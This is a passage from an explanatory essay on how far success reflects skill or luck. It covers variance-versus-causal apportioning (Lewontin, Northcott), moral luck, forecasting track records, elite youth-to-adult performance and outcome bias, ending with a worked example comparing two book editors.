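Pluchino and colleagues also misread one of their results as proof that luck matters more than talent. The talents of the richest people form a bell curve around 0.667, with few very high values. But very talented people are rare among the richest largely because they are rare in the population. The published curves imply that a person with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to finish richest as a person with 0.6. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that talent improves each person's chances.

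They then used the model to compare ways of funding research, and giving everyone an equal grant worked best. With the same total budget, 69% of people with a talent above 0.7 finished with more than their starting capital when everyone received equal grants, compared with 34% when only the richest tenth received them. This result was also nearly certain in advance, since most of the richest tenth already have more than their starting capital.

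Finally, the simulation includes little cumulative advantage in Merton's sense. A rich person gains more from each doubling, but being rich doesn't make the next lucky event more likely.

### How much did quality still matter?

In Music Lab, songs that the independent group liked did better on average in the other worlds too. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. In a later experiment, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed some of their 12,207 participants download counts in reverse order, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Salganik and colleagues point out that social influence is probably stronger outside the laboratory, since their visitors saw no advertising and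 could not discuss the songs with each other.

Giving projects more early success also had a limited effect. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects that received no donation from the researchers attracted other donors, compared with 74% of those that received one and 87% of those that received four. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) quotes one of the researchers, Soong Moon Kang, as saying that such interventions "have much more effect on those coming from very little". In the urn, by contrast, each further success keeps adding to the advantage.

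The Kickstarter and grant experiments can't show directly how much quality matters, because they compare people or projects of roughly equal quality. But the grant data allow a rough comparison. Across all the applicants that Traag and colleagues studied, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers received a later grant, a gap of 11 percentage points. Near the funding line, where quality was about equal, the gap was only two or three points. Most of the winners' advantage therefore came from whatever had made them better applicants. The early grant mattered more in the Dutch programme, where the €180,000 gap at the line was 40% of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants, leaving more than half to be explained by differences that existed before anyone won.

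## Can one person's success be divided between skill and luck?

In the Dutch programme, the effect of narrowly winning an early grant was 40% as large as the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. That figure, like the "70% skill" sometimes assigned to a field, describes how the members of a group differ, and it can be correct for the group without being correct for anyone in it. It therefore does not follow that each winner owes 40% of her later funding to the early grant, or that anyone who succeeds in a "70% skill" field owes 70% of the success to skill.

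Suppose four people are on a quiz show. They earn money by answering questions and then spin a wheel for a bonus. Each would earn the same from the questions on any other evening, so that money comes from skill and the bonus comes from luck.

| Contestant | From questions | From the wheel | Total | Share from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $7,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 | 64% |
| Ben | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 | 100% |
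| Cara | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| Dev | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | 100% |

Skill accounts for 69% of the variance in the totals, but that percentage doesn't apply to any one contestant's winnings. Comparing each contestant with the average doesn't produce a meaningful percentage either. Ben finished $1,000 above average because he earned $3,000 more than average from the questions and $2,000 less from the wheel, so skill would account for 300% of his lead.

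If Cara and Dev had not taken part, skill's share of the variance would have dropped from 69% to zero, because Ana and Ben did equally well on the questions. But Ana would still have won $7,000 from the questions and $4,000 from the wheel.

We can split Ana's winnings because the two parts add up. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin (2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one of them only mixes mortar for the other, it would be senseless to decide who did more by comparing the amounts of mortar and bricks.

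Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives an example from physics. When gravity and electricity both act on a particle, we can ask how much each force contributed to its acceleration, or what difference each force made. The answers are the same because the combined effect is the sum of what each force would have done alone. In many careers, the effects of skill and luck don't add up this way, so we can't divide the success between them.

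### When neither factor works alone

Suppose a television presenter happens to recommend a novel, so 400,000 people hear about it, and 5% of them buy it. A typical novel reaches 100,000 people, and 2% of them buy it. If 5% of the people who hear about this author's books always buy them, we can call that percentage her skill and the size of the audience her opportunity, so her sales are skill × opportunity.

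| | 100,000 people hear of it | 400,000 people hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% buy it | 2,000 copies | 8,000 copies |
| 5% buy it | 5,000 copies | 20,000 copies |

Suppose an author sold 20,000 copies of a book. She would have sold none if nobody had heard about it, or if nobody who heard about it had wanted it. Opportunity and skill therefore each made a difference of 20,000 copies, so the total can't be divided into copies sold through skill and copies sold through opportunity.

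Another way to split the credit is to use logarithms. The author sold ten times as many copies as a typical novelist because she was 2.5 times as persuasive and had four times the audience, so skill accounts for 40% of her lead on a logarithmic scale. This is a reasonable way to divide a ratio, and the Q-model of scientific careers does the same. But it doesn't divide the copies themselves, and the result depends on what we call typical. If typical novels persuaded 4% of the people who heard about them, skill's share would fall to 14%, even though the author and her sales would be the same.

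Lewontin argued that scientists who couldn't divide a single outcome had instead divided the variance in a population, almost without noticing that this was a different question. He was criticising the use of heritability, the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences, to judge how far a change of environment could alter a human trait. A trait can be 100% heritable and still change completely when the environment does. Similarly, if every novel reached exactly 100,000 people, all the variance in sales would come from skill, but a television recommendation could still quadruple any author's sales.

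We also can't infer from a variance share what would happen if we removed one source of variance. With one novelist in each of the table's four cells, differences in opportunity would account for 59% of the variance in sales, differences in skill for 30%, and the way the two combine for 11%. If a scheme gave every novel an audience of 500,000, differences in opportunity would disappear, but sales would become more unequal. Their standard deviation would rise from about 6,800 copies to 7,500, because a larger audience magnifies differences in skill.

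Defenders of additive models often call them good first approximations. Lewontin replies that they are valid only near the population average. That may be good enough for ordinary golf scores, but it is a serious limitation for exceptional careers, which are by definition far from the average.

### Compared with what?

A cause can contribute to an outcome and still make no difference to it. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, discusses an example of Sober's in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot was decisive if the alternative was nobody shooting, but it made no difference if the alternative was Watson shooting. Similarly, a founder may owe her first investment to a chance meeting on a train, but if three other investors were ready to offer the same terms, the meeting made little difference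 to her career.

Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, argues that we can measure a cause's effect in a single case if we say what we are comparing it with:

$$\text{effect of a cause} = \text{actual outcome} - \text{outcome under a stated alternative}$$

To measure a cause's effect, everything else must stay the same except what the cause itself would have changed. For instance, the effect of a substitute in a football match depends on which player the substitute replaces.

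For the novelist, the effect of skill depends on the alternative book:

| Alternative book, with the same audience | Copies it would have sold | Effect of the author's skill |
|---|---|---|
| One that nobody wants | 0 | 20,000 |
| A typical novel (2% buy it) | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Another very good novel (4.5% buy it) | 18,000 | 2,000 |

All three answers are correct. People who disagree about how much an author's talent mattered may simply have different alternatives in mind.

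The effects of skill and opportunity need not add up to the total. The author's skill added 12,000 copies compared with a typical novel reaching the same audience, and her opportunity added 15,000 compared with her novel reaching a typical one. These effects sum to 27,000, but she sold only 18,000 more copies than a typical novelist. Northcott finds the same pattern in an invented example about race, education and earnings, and argues that it isn't a contradiction because there is no fixed amount of credit to divide among the causes.

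To use this measure, we have to know what would have happened otherwise, which is often the hardest part of judging a career. If the presenter recommended the novel because it was good, a typical novel would have had neither the recommendation nor the large audience, and would have sold 2,000 copies instead of 8,000. The effect of the author's skill then rises from 12,000 copies to 18,000.

The answer also depends on which outcome we want to explain. Northcott gives the example of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. On that assumption, each army made the whole difference between victory and defeat, however many soldiers it sent. Luck can play a similar role in many contests. In Robert Frank's simulated contests, luck counted for only 2% of each score. But if the winner would have finished second with average luck, luck made the whole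 difference to who won, even though it hardly affected the winner's score.

Northcott's measure is more useful than a variance share for decisions about one case. Suppose a farmer gets a yield of 4 units per plant. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6 and a new strain of plant would raise it to 8, but the two work badly together and would give only 2. She can afford just one, so she should buy the new strain. Yet if we average over all four combinations, the old and new strains both yield 5, so in an analysis of variance the choice of strain has no average effect, while the choice of greenhouse does. The average includes using the new greenhouse and new strain together, which the farmer would never choose. A writer deciding whether to spend a year improving her work or promoting it should likewise ask what each would add to her own career.

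### Shares that add up to 100%

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a method that gives shares adding up to 100%. Their main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data they use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Their method assigns 52% of the responsibility to smoking, 46% to asbestos and 3% to other causes (rounded). They note that the same logic can assign credit for good outcomes.

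In an invented example, a screenwriter's chance of selling a first script is 1% with neither skill nor a lucky introduction to a producer, 5% with skill alone, 4% with an introduction alone and 20% with both. A skilled writer gets an introduction and sells her script. How much of the credit belongs to her skill?

Of 100 writers with both advantages, 20 sell a script. Some of those 20 would have succeeded with only one advantage, or with neither. The four success rates don't determine exactly how many, but they limit the possibilities. The table shows the two extremes.

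| What the writer needed in order to succeed | Writers, first extreme | Writers, second extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1 | 1 |
| Skill | 4 | 1 |
| An introduction | 3 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 15 |

Luo and colleagues' basic rule gives all the credit to a factor that was needed by itself, and splits the credit equally when either would have been enough or both were necessary. Skill then gets 50%, the introduction 45% and other causes 5%. These shares are the same at both extremes, so the method can calculate them from the success rates alone:

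$$\text{skill's share} = \frac{p_{\text{both}} + p_{\text{skill}} - p_{\text{luck}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{2\,p_{\text{both}}} = \frac{20 + 5 - 4 - 1}{40} = 50\%$$

Here each $p$ is the percentage of writers who succeed with the advantages named, and "luck" means the introduction alone.

But the equal split is a choice. If we gave skill three-quarters of the credit whenever either advantage alone would have been enough or both were necessary, its share would be between 65% and 73%. So we could describe this writer's success as 50% skill or 70% skill without disagreeing about the facts. Similarly, in the lung cancer example, a rule that holds the employer more responsible raises asbestos's share from 46% to between 56% and 57%. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to people who know the field.

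The method also makes demanding assumptions about the facts:

- Neither factor affects the other. In a real career, skilled writers may attract more introductions, and an early introduction may lead to work that makes a writer more skilled.
- The people with each advantage are otherwise comparable. If persistent writers practise more and also meet more producers, persistence may explain part of what the method attributes to skill and introductions.
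- Neither factor ever prevents success. An introduction to the wrong producer might do exactly that.

The method handles only outcomes that either happen or don't, so it could address whether a writer sold a script but not how much she earned. Its 50% is an average over people with the same advantages and the same result, so this particular writer may have needed only skill or only the introduction. Where skill and luck interact, Northcott's measure is usually the better guide to a single career, because it makes the comparison explicit and doesn't need a rule for sharing credit.

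### Is talent itself luck?

Some people object that skill is a form of luck too. Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first teacher, and even the willingness to practise may have causes that nobody chooses.

Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, calls this *constitutive luck*, or luck in what kind of person one is, including one's abilities and temperament. Writing about moral praise and blame, he considers the idea that the credit or blame people deserve for something depends only on "that fraction of it which is under one's control". Applied consistently, this idea requires us to disregard how a person's actions turned out, the situations they faced, their character, and eventually even their choices, since earlier causes shaped those too. Nothing then seems left to praise or blame. Nagel considers this a genuine problem with no satisfactory solution.

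His phrase also assumes that an outcome has such a fraction. The proposal in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) to base partial responsibility on partial causal contribution faces a similar difficulty. The novelist's 20,000 copies can't be separated into those that came from her and those that came from the presenter, so an account of this kind needs either an alternative scenario for comparison or a rule for sharing credit before it can assign her a share.

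The philosopher John Rawls made a related argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents or social position. He held that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of natural endowments", and objected to economic systems that let such accidents determine people's shares of income. *Rawls against desert*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, stresses that his remark about endowments concerns the choice of rules for a whole society, not what a talented person should receive under rules already in place.

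Robert Frank, in *Success and Luck*, counts ability and the inclination to work hard as luck, since both depend on genes and upbringing. He argues that successful people who overlook their luck become less willing to pay for the public investments that helped them succeed.

On the opposing view, people can deserve what they achieve with talents they didn't deserve. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that whatever makes someone deserving need not itself be deserved. A violinist can deserve applause for her playing even though she did nothing to deserve her good hearing. A nurse didn't choose her kind temperament, but most people think her patients owe her thanks. *Individual Moral Responsibility and Luck* (2002) argues similarly, against Nagel, that people may deserve blame even if luck affects their characters, circumstances and results.

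This seems right about applause and thanks, because ordinary praise doesn't require people to have created their own abilities, but it doesn't show that people deserve everything the market pays them. A runner can deserve to win a race without deserving a prize of $1 million rather than $1,000, since the size of the prize may depend on how many people watch the sport.

Denying that people deserve their talents doesn't settle how to distribute income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out a cautious version of the argument for redistribution, which starts with a presumption in favour of equality and uses luck only to answer the objection that redistribution takes away what people have earned. Someone who rejects that presumption could agree that talent is undeserved and still oppose redistribution.

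### Credit is not evidence

A success can be evidence of skill whether or not the person deserves praise for that skill. Suppose two chess fans disagree about whether a champion deserves praise for her talent. One thinks she earned it through years of practice, and the other thinks her genes and parents explain both the talent and the practice. They should still offer the same odds on her next match, because her record is equally strong evidence of skill whichever of them is right.

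The two fans may also mean different things by "luck". Someone who calls the champion lucky to have been born with a good memory means that she didn't choose it. But her memory will help her in the next tournament too, so it still counts as skill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that uses the distinction between credit and evidence to explain why people blame a murderer more than someone who tried to kill and failed. Observers rarely know exactly what either person intended, and a completed murder is some evidence of a more serious commitment. If observers knew that both people had the same intentions and determination, they might blame them equally.

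Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery give this explanation some support. Participants who compared two people whose cases differed only in the outcome tended to blame them equally. Participants who saw only one case blamed the person more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they judged that person to have been more negligent. Readers of a successful founder's biography also see only one case, so they may credit the founder with unusually good judgement because the company succeeded, though another founder might have made the same decisions and failed.

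## When does a past record predict future performance?

An investor considering that founder's next company has to predict a new result, which takes more than explaining the old one. In the full golf league, a player who beat the average by 5 strokes a round over 16 rounds should beat it by about 4.5 in the next round. Her record is a good guide because the league meets five conditions that careers often don't.

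1. The record contains many independent trials. Good and bad luck cancel out only over separate attempts, so ten results that all follow from one decision are little better than one.
2. Competitors differ widely in skill. If they are nearly equal, even a large difference between their records is mostly luck.
3. The next task and its surroundings resemble the old ones. A record shows how good someone was at what they did then.
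4. Luck does not carry over from one trial to the next. If it does, a lucky start can look like a long run of skilled performances.
5. Nobody removes the advantage. Rivals can copy a good method or learn to counter it, and investors can pour money into a fund until its manager no longer beats the market, as Berk and Green argued.

The first three conditions fit into one formula. Let $n$ be the number of trials, $k$ the number at which reliability reaches one half, and $r$ the correlation between people's skill at the old task and their skill at the new one. If skill varies equally widely in both tasks, then

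$$\text{expected margin next time} = r \times \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{past margin}$$

Suppose the golfer moves to a league that plays on windy seaside courses, where $r$ is 0.5. Her expected margin drops from 4.5 strokes to 2.25. A longer record can't make up for the change of task. If hers had covered 64 rounds instead of 16, the forecast would rise only to 2.4.

The task can also change while someone stays in the same job. After 2012, deep learning displaced many older methods in machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that researchers who had been successful before the change were slower to adapt, and that sticking to old directions reduced researchers' impact. Age explained almost none of the decline.

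The fourth condition matters a great deal when hiring someone to do the job elsewhere, but less when predicting their next result in the same setting, because lasting luck will probably help them there again.

### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when we should trust the quick judgement of an experienced professional. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They agreed on two requirements. The environment must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the professional must have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt feedback.

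Firefighters and nurses often work in environments regular enough to learn from. Kahneman and Klein thought that people who pick individual shares or make long-term political forecasts do not, because the outcomes are nearly unpredictable from the available information. They gave poker as an example of an environment that is uncertain but still regular enough to learn from.

These requirements concern whether skill can develop, so we can check them before looking at anyone's record. If a field provides no useful signs, people can't learn to read them even in twenty years, and we should expect competitors to differ little in that kind of skill. When someone in such a field has an impressive record, we should move our estimate of their skill closer to the average than we would for the same record in a field with clear signs and quick feedback.

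Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting people, so his excellent record over many trials was no evidence that he could diagnose typhoid.

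Kahneman and Klein agreed that a professional's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is sound, and that people whose judgements succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill. They also pointed out that professionals can be expert at some parts of a job and not others, but may feel equally confident about both.

### Forecasters who stay on top

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, had shown that political experts were poor at long-range forecasting. He then helped run a project that competed in a forecasting tournament held by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability that particular events would happen, usually within about a year. The project scored every forecast, so nobody could build a reputation on one dramatic success alone.

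In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between individuals' accuracy in one year and their accuracy in the next. If luck in the two years was unrelated, this is the reliability of a year's record. It is far higher than the 0.08 for a year's return in the study of large value funds, largely because a forecaster answers many questions in a year. If forecasters typically answered 100 independent questions a year, $k$ would be about 54, and a single question would have a reliability of only 0.02.

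After the first year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next, which is more than lasting skill alone would explain. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of the top 2% should stay there the next year.

The likely reason is that the project put superforecasters in teams with one another. As a group, they increased their lead instead of regressing towards the mean, and Tetlock and Gardner suggest that the recognition and the stimulating teammates made them better. The correlation is therefore a safer guide than the 70% to how well a year's record indicates skill, because the 70% includes the benefits of having been selected. Some of those benefits may have been gains in skill, if the superforecasters learned methods from their teammates that they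 could keep using alone.

### Young stars and adult champions

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. Their review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, drew on 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults at the top of their fields, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers.

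The review's largest body of evidence comes from Olympic sports. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not competed internationally as juniors. Combining these figures, the review reports that nearly 90% of athletes who competed internationally at either level did so at only one. It gives similar figures when comparing chess players ranked in the world's top ten under the age of 14 with those ranked in the top ten as adults, and top school pupils with top university students.

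The "nearly 90%" figure, which is easy to misread, is the share of people who reached only one of the two levels, out of everyone who reached either. If there were 100 elite juniors and 100 elite seniors, and half of each group belonged to both, the figure would be 67%, because 100 of the 150 people would have reached only one level.

The figure also has a high minimum when the groups differ in size. The chess data included 77 highly ranked children and 26 highly ranked adults. Even if all 26 adults had been among the 77 children, 66% of the people would have been in only one group. The review also reports that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. The lowest possible figure was 80%, because the second group is five times as large.

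Junior success is still strong evidence of future success. Across seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times as high for athletes who had reached junior ones as for those who had not. Fewer than 1% of young athletes reach the junior championships. Combined, the published figures imply roughly the following for 100,000 young athletes.

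| | Number of athletes | Later reach senior international level | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached junior international level | 950 | 170 | 18% |
| Did not | 99,050 | 440 | 0.4% |

Most of the adult internationals come from the second row because it contains over a hundred times as many people. Güllich and colleagues make this point, but they also advise training programmes that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion". That advice goes too far, because a programme with 950 places would include about 170 future internationals if it chose the best juniors and about six if it chose at random. Their better argument is that choosing only the best juniors would miss 440 other future internationals, so a programme should look for additional signs of promise and leave a way in for late developers.

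Junior results also become more informative as athletes get older. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations*, a review of the sports data, reports that only 2.5% of senior international medallists had won a junior international medal in the youngest age group for which it has figures, compared with 16.0% in the next and 31.4% in the oldest. A 14-year-old's results depend partly on how early he has grown and how much he has already practised. Other children can catch up on both, so this part of his advantage may disappear by adulthood even though it lasts for several junior seasons.

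### Is early success a bad sign among the best?

Güllich and colleagues also report that, among adults at the highest levels, those with the best peak performances tended to have been less successful when young. This held when they compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who had only reached national class, and 330 Nobel laureates with 1,595 nominees who had not won.

In chess, players who reached the world's top three were on average 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those who reached only fourth to tenth place, enough to score about 57% against them. But at 14, the future top-three players had been 62 points weaker than the other group. This comparison involved only 24 players.

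The best adults had also practised more widely. World-class athletes had, on average, taken part in two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. The review offers three possible explanations. People who try several fields may be more likely to find the one that suits them, varied practice may make them better learners, and gentler early training may protect them from injury and burnout.

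Critics replied that the pattern could come from studying only people who had succeeded. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the blog Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, but "conditioning on elite status reverses the association". The economist Tyler Cowen raised the same concern in his Marginal Revolution post *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), remarking that short players seem to do well in today's NBA.

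Cowen's example involves Berkson's paradox. *Jumping to Conclusions* explains that basketball teams select players for both height and jumping ability, which creates a relationship between the two among those selected. A short player needs some other outstanding ability to reach the NBA, so shorter professionals may jump higher than taller ones even if height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population.

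But this doesn't fully explain the surprising result from Güllich and colleagues, because it accounts for a trade-off between two things that help people succeed, such as height and jumping, and their result concerns early and adult success. If researchers choose people purely by adult performance, and early and adult performance follow the usual bell-shaped pattern with a positive correlation, the very best adults should still have better early records than those just below them. The difference would be smaller than in the whole population, but it wouldn't reverse.

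The reversal can occur if early success also affects who gets into the sample. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 young athletes are early stars. As adults, 10% of the stars and 1% of the others have world-class ability, and another 20% of the stars and 4% of the others have national-class ability. Suppose also that all the world-class athletes keep competing. All the national-class early stars do too, because they have sponsors and places in training squads, but only a sixth of the other national-class athletes can afford to continue.

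| | Early stars | Others | Share who were early stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-class | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| National-class, everyone | 200 | 360 | 36% |
| National-class, still competing | 200 | 60 | 77% |

Among the athletes still competing, the best were less likely than the others to have been early stars (53% compared with 77%). Yet early stars were ten times as likely as other children to become world-class. In Nivard's simulations, too, entry into the elite sample depends on both early and adult performance.

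We don't know how much of the real pattern comes from selection of this kind. It could happen because federations support former junior champions, and scientists who became famous early may find it easier to attract Nobel nominations. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics to show that predictors can weaken or reverse through selection alone. The results depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

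In their review, Güllich and colleagues considered whether two statistical artefacts, regression to the mean and the narrow range of ability among elite performers, could explain their results. They argued that neither would explain a negative relationship, and they are right. Regression to the mean would make future champions' early results less outstanding, but not worse than the early results of people who became slightly weaker adult performers. Nivard's objection concerns selection, which their argument doesn't address.

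The negative relationship is therefore weak evidence that early specialisation harms children's prospects. It is even less useful for predicting which children will succeed, because nobody choosing among 12-year-olds knows which of them will be in the adult elite. The choice is among all the children, and in that group early success is a very good sign. To learn whether trying several sports helps, researchers would need to follow all the children who started, preferably after randomly assigning some to broader training.

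### Differences nobody could have predicted

Daniel and Todd distinguish between *ex-post* differences in performance, which we see in completed work, and *ex-ante* differences, which are differences between our best predictions of how people will do. An employer choosing among applicants needs to know the ex-ante differences, but most figures about star performers describe ex-post ones. In the golf league, the best 1% of scores in a round average about 13 strokes better than the mean, but we should expect the players who shot them to beat the mean by only about 5 strokes in the next round.

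Measured after the fact, people's results differ much more in some fields than in others. Daniel and Todd found that in fields with heavy-tailed results, the top 1% of people account for anywhere from 4% to over 80% of the total. In simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier, their share is between 3% and 3.7%. These figures alone aren't enough to decide how much an employer should pay for a promising applicant, because even where the top 1% produce half the output, it might be impossible to tell in advance who they will be.

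Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence of large differences in performance that can be predicted in advance in science. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Daniel and Todd think large predictable differences are probably common in other complex work where output can grow very large, but they call this debatable, and they became slightly less confident of it after their research.

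Prediction also tends to be easier across a whole field than among its best members, because skill varies more widely across the whole field. In the discussion of the essay, Todd suggests that many things predict which start-ups investors will pick as the best 1% to 5%, but that success within that group is mostly luck. Another participant cited a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. The results for badly rated inventions are known because many inventors went ahead anyway. A reader of the study added that the raters were much worse at distinguishing between inventions in the middle of the range.

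### How people judge results

People often judge the quality of a decision by a single result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* in 1988. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students who read that the man had survived rated the decision more highly than students who read that he had died. Both groups had all the information the physician had, so knowing the outcome gave them no further evidence of the decision's quality. When asked, participants said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

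Outcomes are useful evidence if we don't know what the decision-maker knew or how hard they worked. In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) found that luck biased people's judgements of how well someone had worked for them, even when they could see the person's effort exactly. Having independent third parties make the judgements didn't solve the problem, and neither did controlling what information people received.

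Professionals also overreact to chance results when their own jobs depend on the outcome. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* describes a study of how NBA coaches react to close games. The difference between winning and losing by one point is almost no evidence of how good a team is, but the rate at which coaches kept the same starting players was 17% lower after a one-point loss than after a one-point win. They overreacted even when the opponent's free-throw shooting, which a coach can't affect, caused the result.

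Luck of that kind can decide many close games. A team takes about 25 free throws in a game and makes 75% of them on average, or just under 19. By chance alone, it will make 21 or more in about one game in five. Those two extra points can turn the opponent's one-point win into a one-point loss, and a coach is more likely to drop a player after a loss.

The same bias affects how coaches and managers are judged. Jedelhauser (2024) measured luck in European football by injuries to opposing players, which make a match easier for reasons unrelated to the manager. This luck affected which managers clubs dismissed, especially when the club was under pressure to perform. The effect came mainly from bad luck, so clubs seem to have been quicker to sack unlucky managers than to spare lucky ones.

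Experience may reduce the bias. Yashiki (2025) found that sports managers kept fielding players who had succeeded by chance, and overrated the random successes of white players more than those of players from racial minorities. More experienced managers were less biased. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second requirement, because a manager who selects a team every few days gets plenty of feedback on whether recent success predicts performance. Directors decide whether to dismiss a manager far less often, so they get less feedback.

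A good record at one task can also mislead people about how well someone will do at another. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether top performers give the best advice. Participants played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players was no more helpful than advice from the rest, but the people who received it thought it had helped them more, even though they didn't know how well their advisers had played. The best players had written more advice, and readers seem to have assumed that more advice was better advice.

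The result comes from a simple game and may not hold in other fields. A surgeon, for example, probably learns more from an excellent colleague than from a poor one. But in the game, the correlation $r$ between how well people played and how well they advised was close to zero. A founder's advice on how to succeed therefore needs its own evidence, such as whether people who followed it did better than similar people who didn't.

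### An editor's record

Suppose that a publisher wants someone to choose its popular history books and is considering Nina, who has spent ten years buying first novels for another company. Of the 40 novels she bought, 20 made a profit. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

To interpret Nina's record, we need a base rate. At publishers of similar size, 30% of first novels make a profit, and editors' long-run success rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A true rate of 50% would put Nina almost three standard deviations above the average editor, so some of her success was probably luck. With this spread of skill, an editor's record reaches a reliability of 0.5 after about 42 books. Nina's record of 40 books has a reliability of 0.49, which shrinks her estimated rate from 50% to about 40%.

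But the books were not all independent trials. Twelve of them were thrillers that she bought during a craze for the genre, and nine of those made a profit. If we count the twelve thrillers as one success, she has 12 successes in 29 trials, and the estimate falls to about 35%. This is probably too low, since choosing the right thrillers may have taken some judgement, but it is more realistic than counting them as twelve separate trials.

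Her methods provide further evidence. Before buying a book, Nina writes a page on who will want it and why, and a year later she compares the page with the sales. If editors who work this way have an average success rate of 33%, we should shrink her record towards 33% instead of 30%, which raises the estimate to about 36%. Her methods change the estimate only a little because her record is already fairly long. If she had bought only two books, her results would get less than 5% of the weight, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on her methods.

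Some of Nina's skill should transfer to history books, such as her habit of checking her predictions. Her feel for fiction may not, and her advantage from literary agents, who began sending her their best novels after her early successes, will not. Suppose that editors' skill at the two jobs has a correlation of 0.5, that skill varies as widely in history as in fiction, and that 40% of popular history books make a profit. Nina is about 6 percentage points better than the average fiction editor, so we should expect her to be about 3 points better than the average history editor, with a success rate of 43%.

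The other candidate, Omar, has bought 24 popular history books, and 12 made a profit. His record is shorter than Nina's and only 10 percentage points above the average for his field, while hers is 20 points above. But he has been doing the job the publisher wants done. After shrinkage, his estimated success rate is also 43%, so the publisher has no reason to prefer either candidate based on their records.

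If the publisher chooses Nina, her first few years will be weak evidence of whether it chose well. Even if the estimate is right, there is roughly a one in four chance that ten or fewer of her first 30 history books will make a profit. If exactly ten do, the publisher should lower its estimate of her rate from 43% to about 40%, which is the average for a history editor. It would therefore gain nothing by replacing her with an average one.
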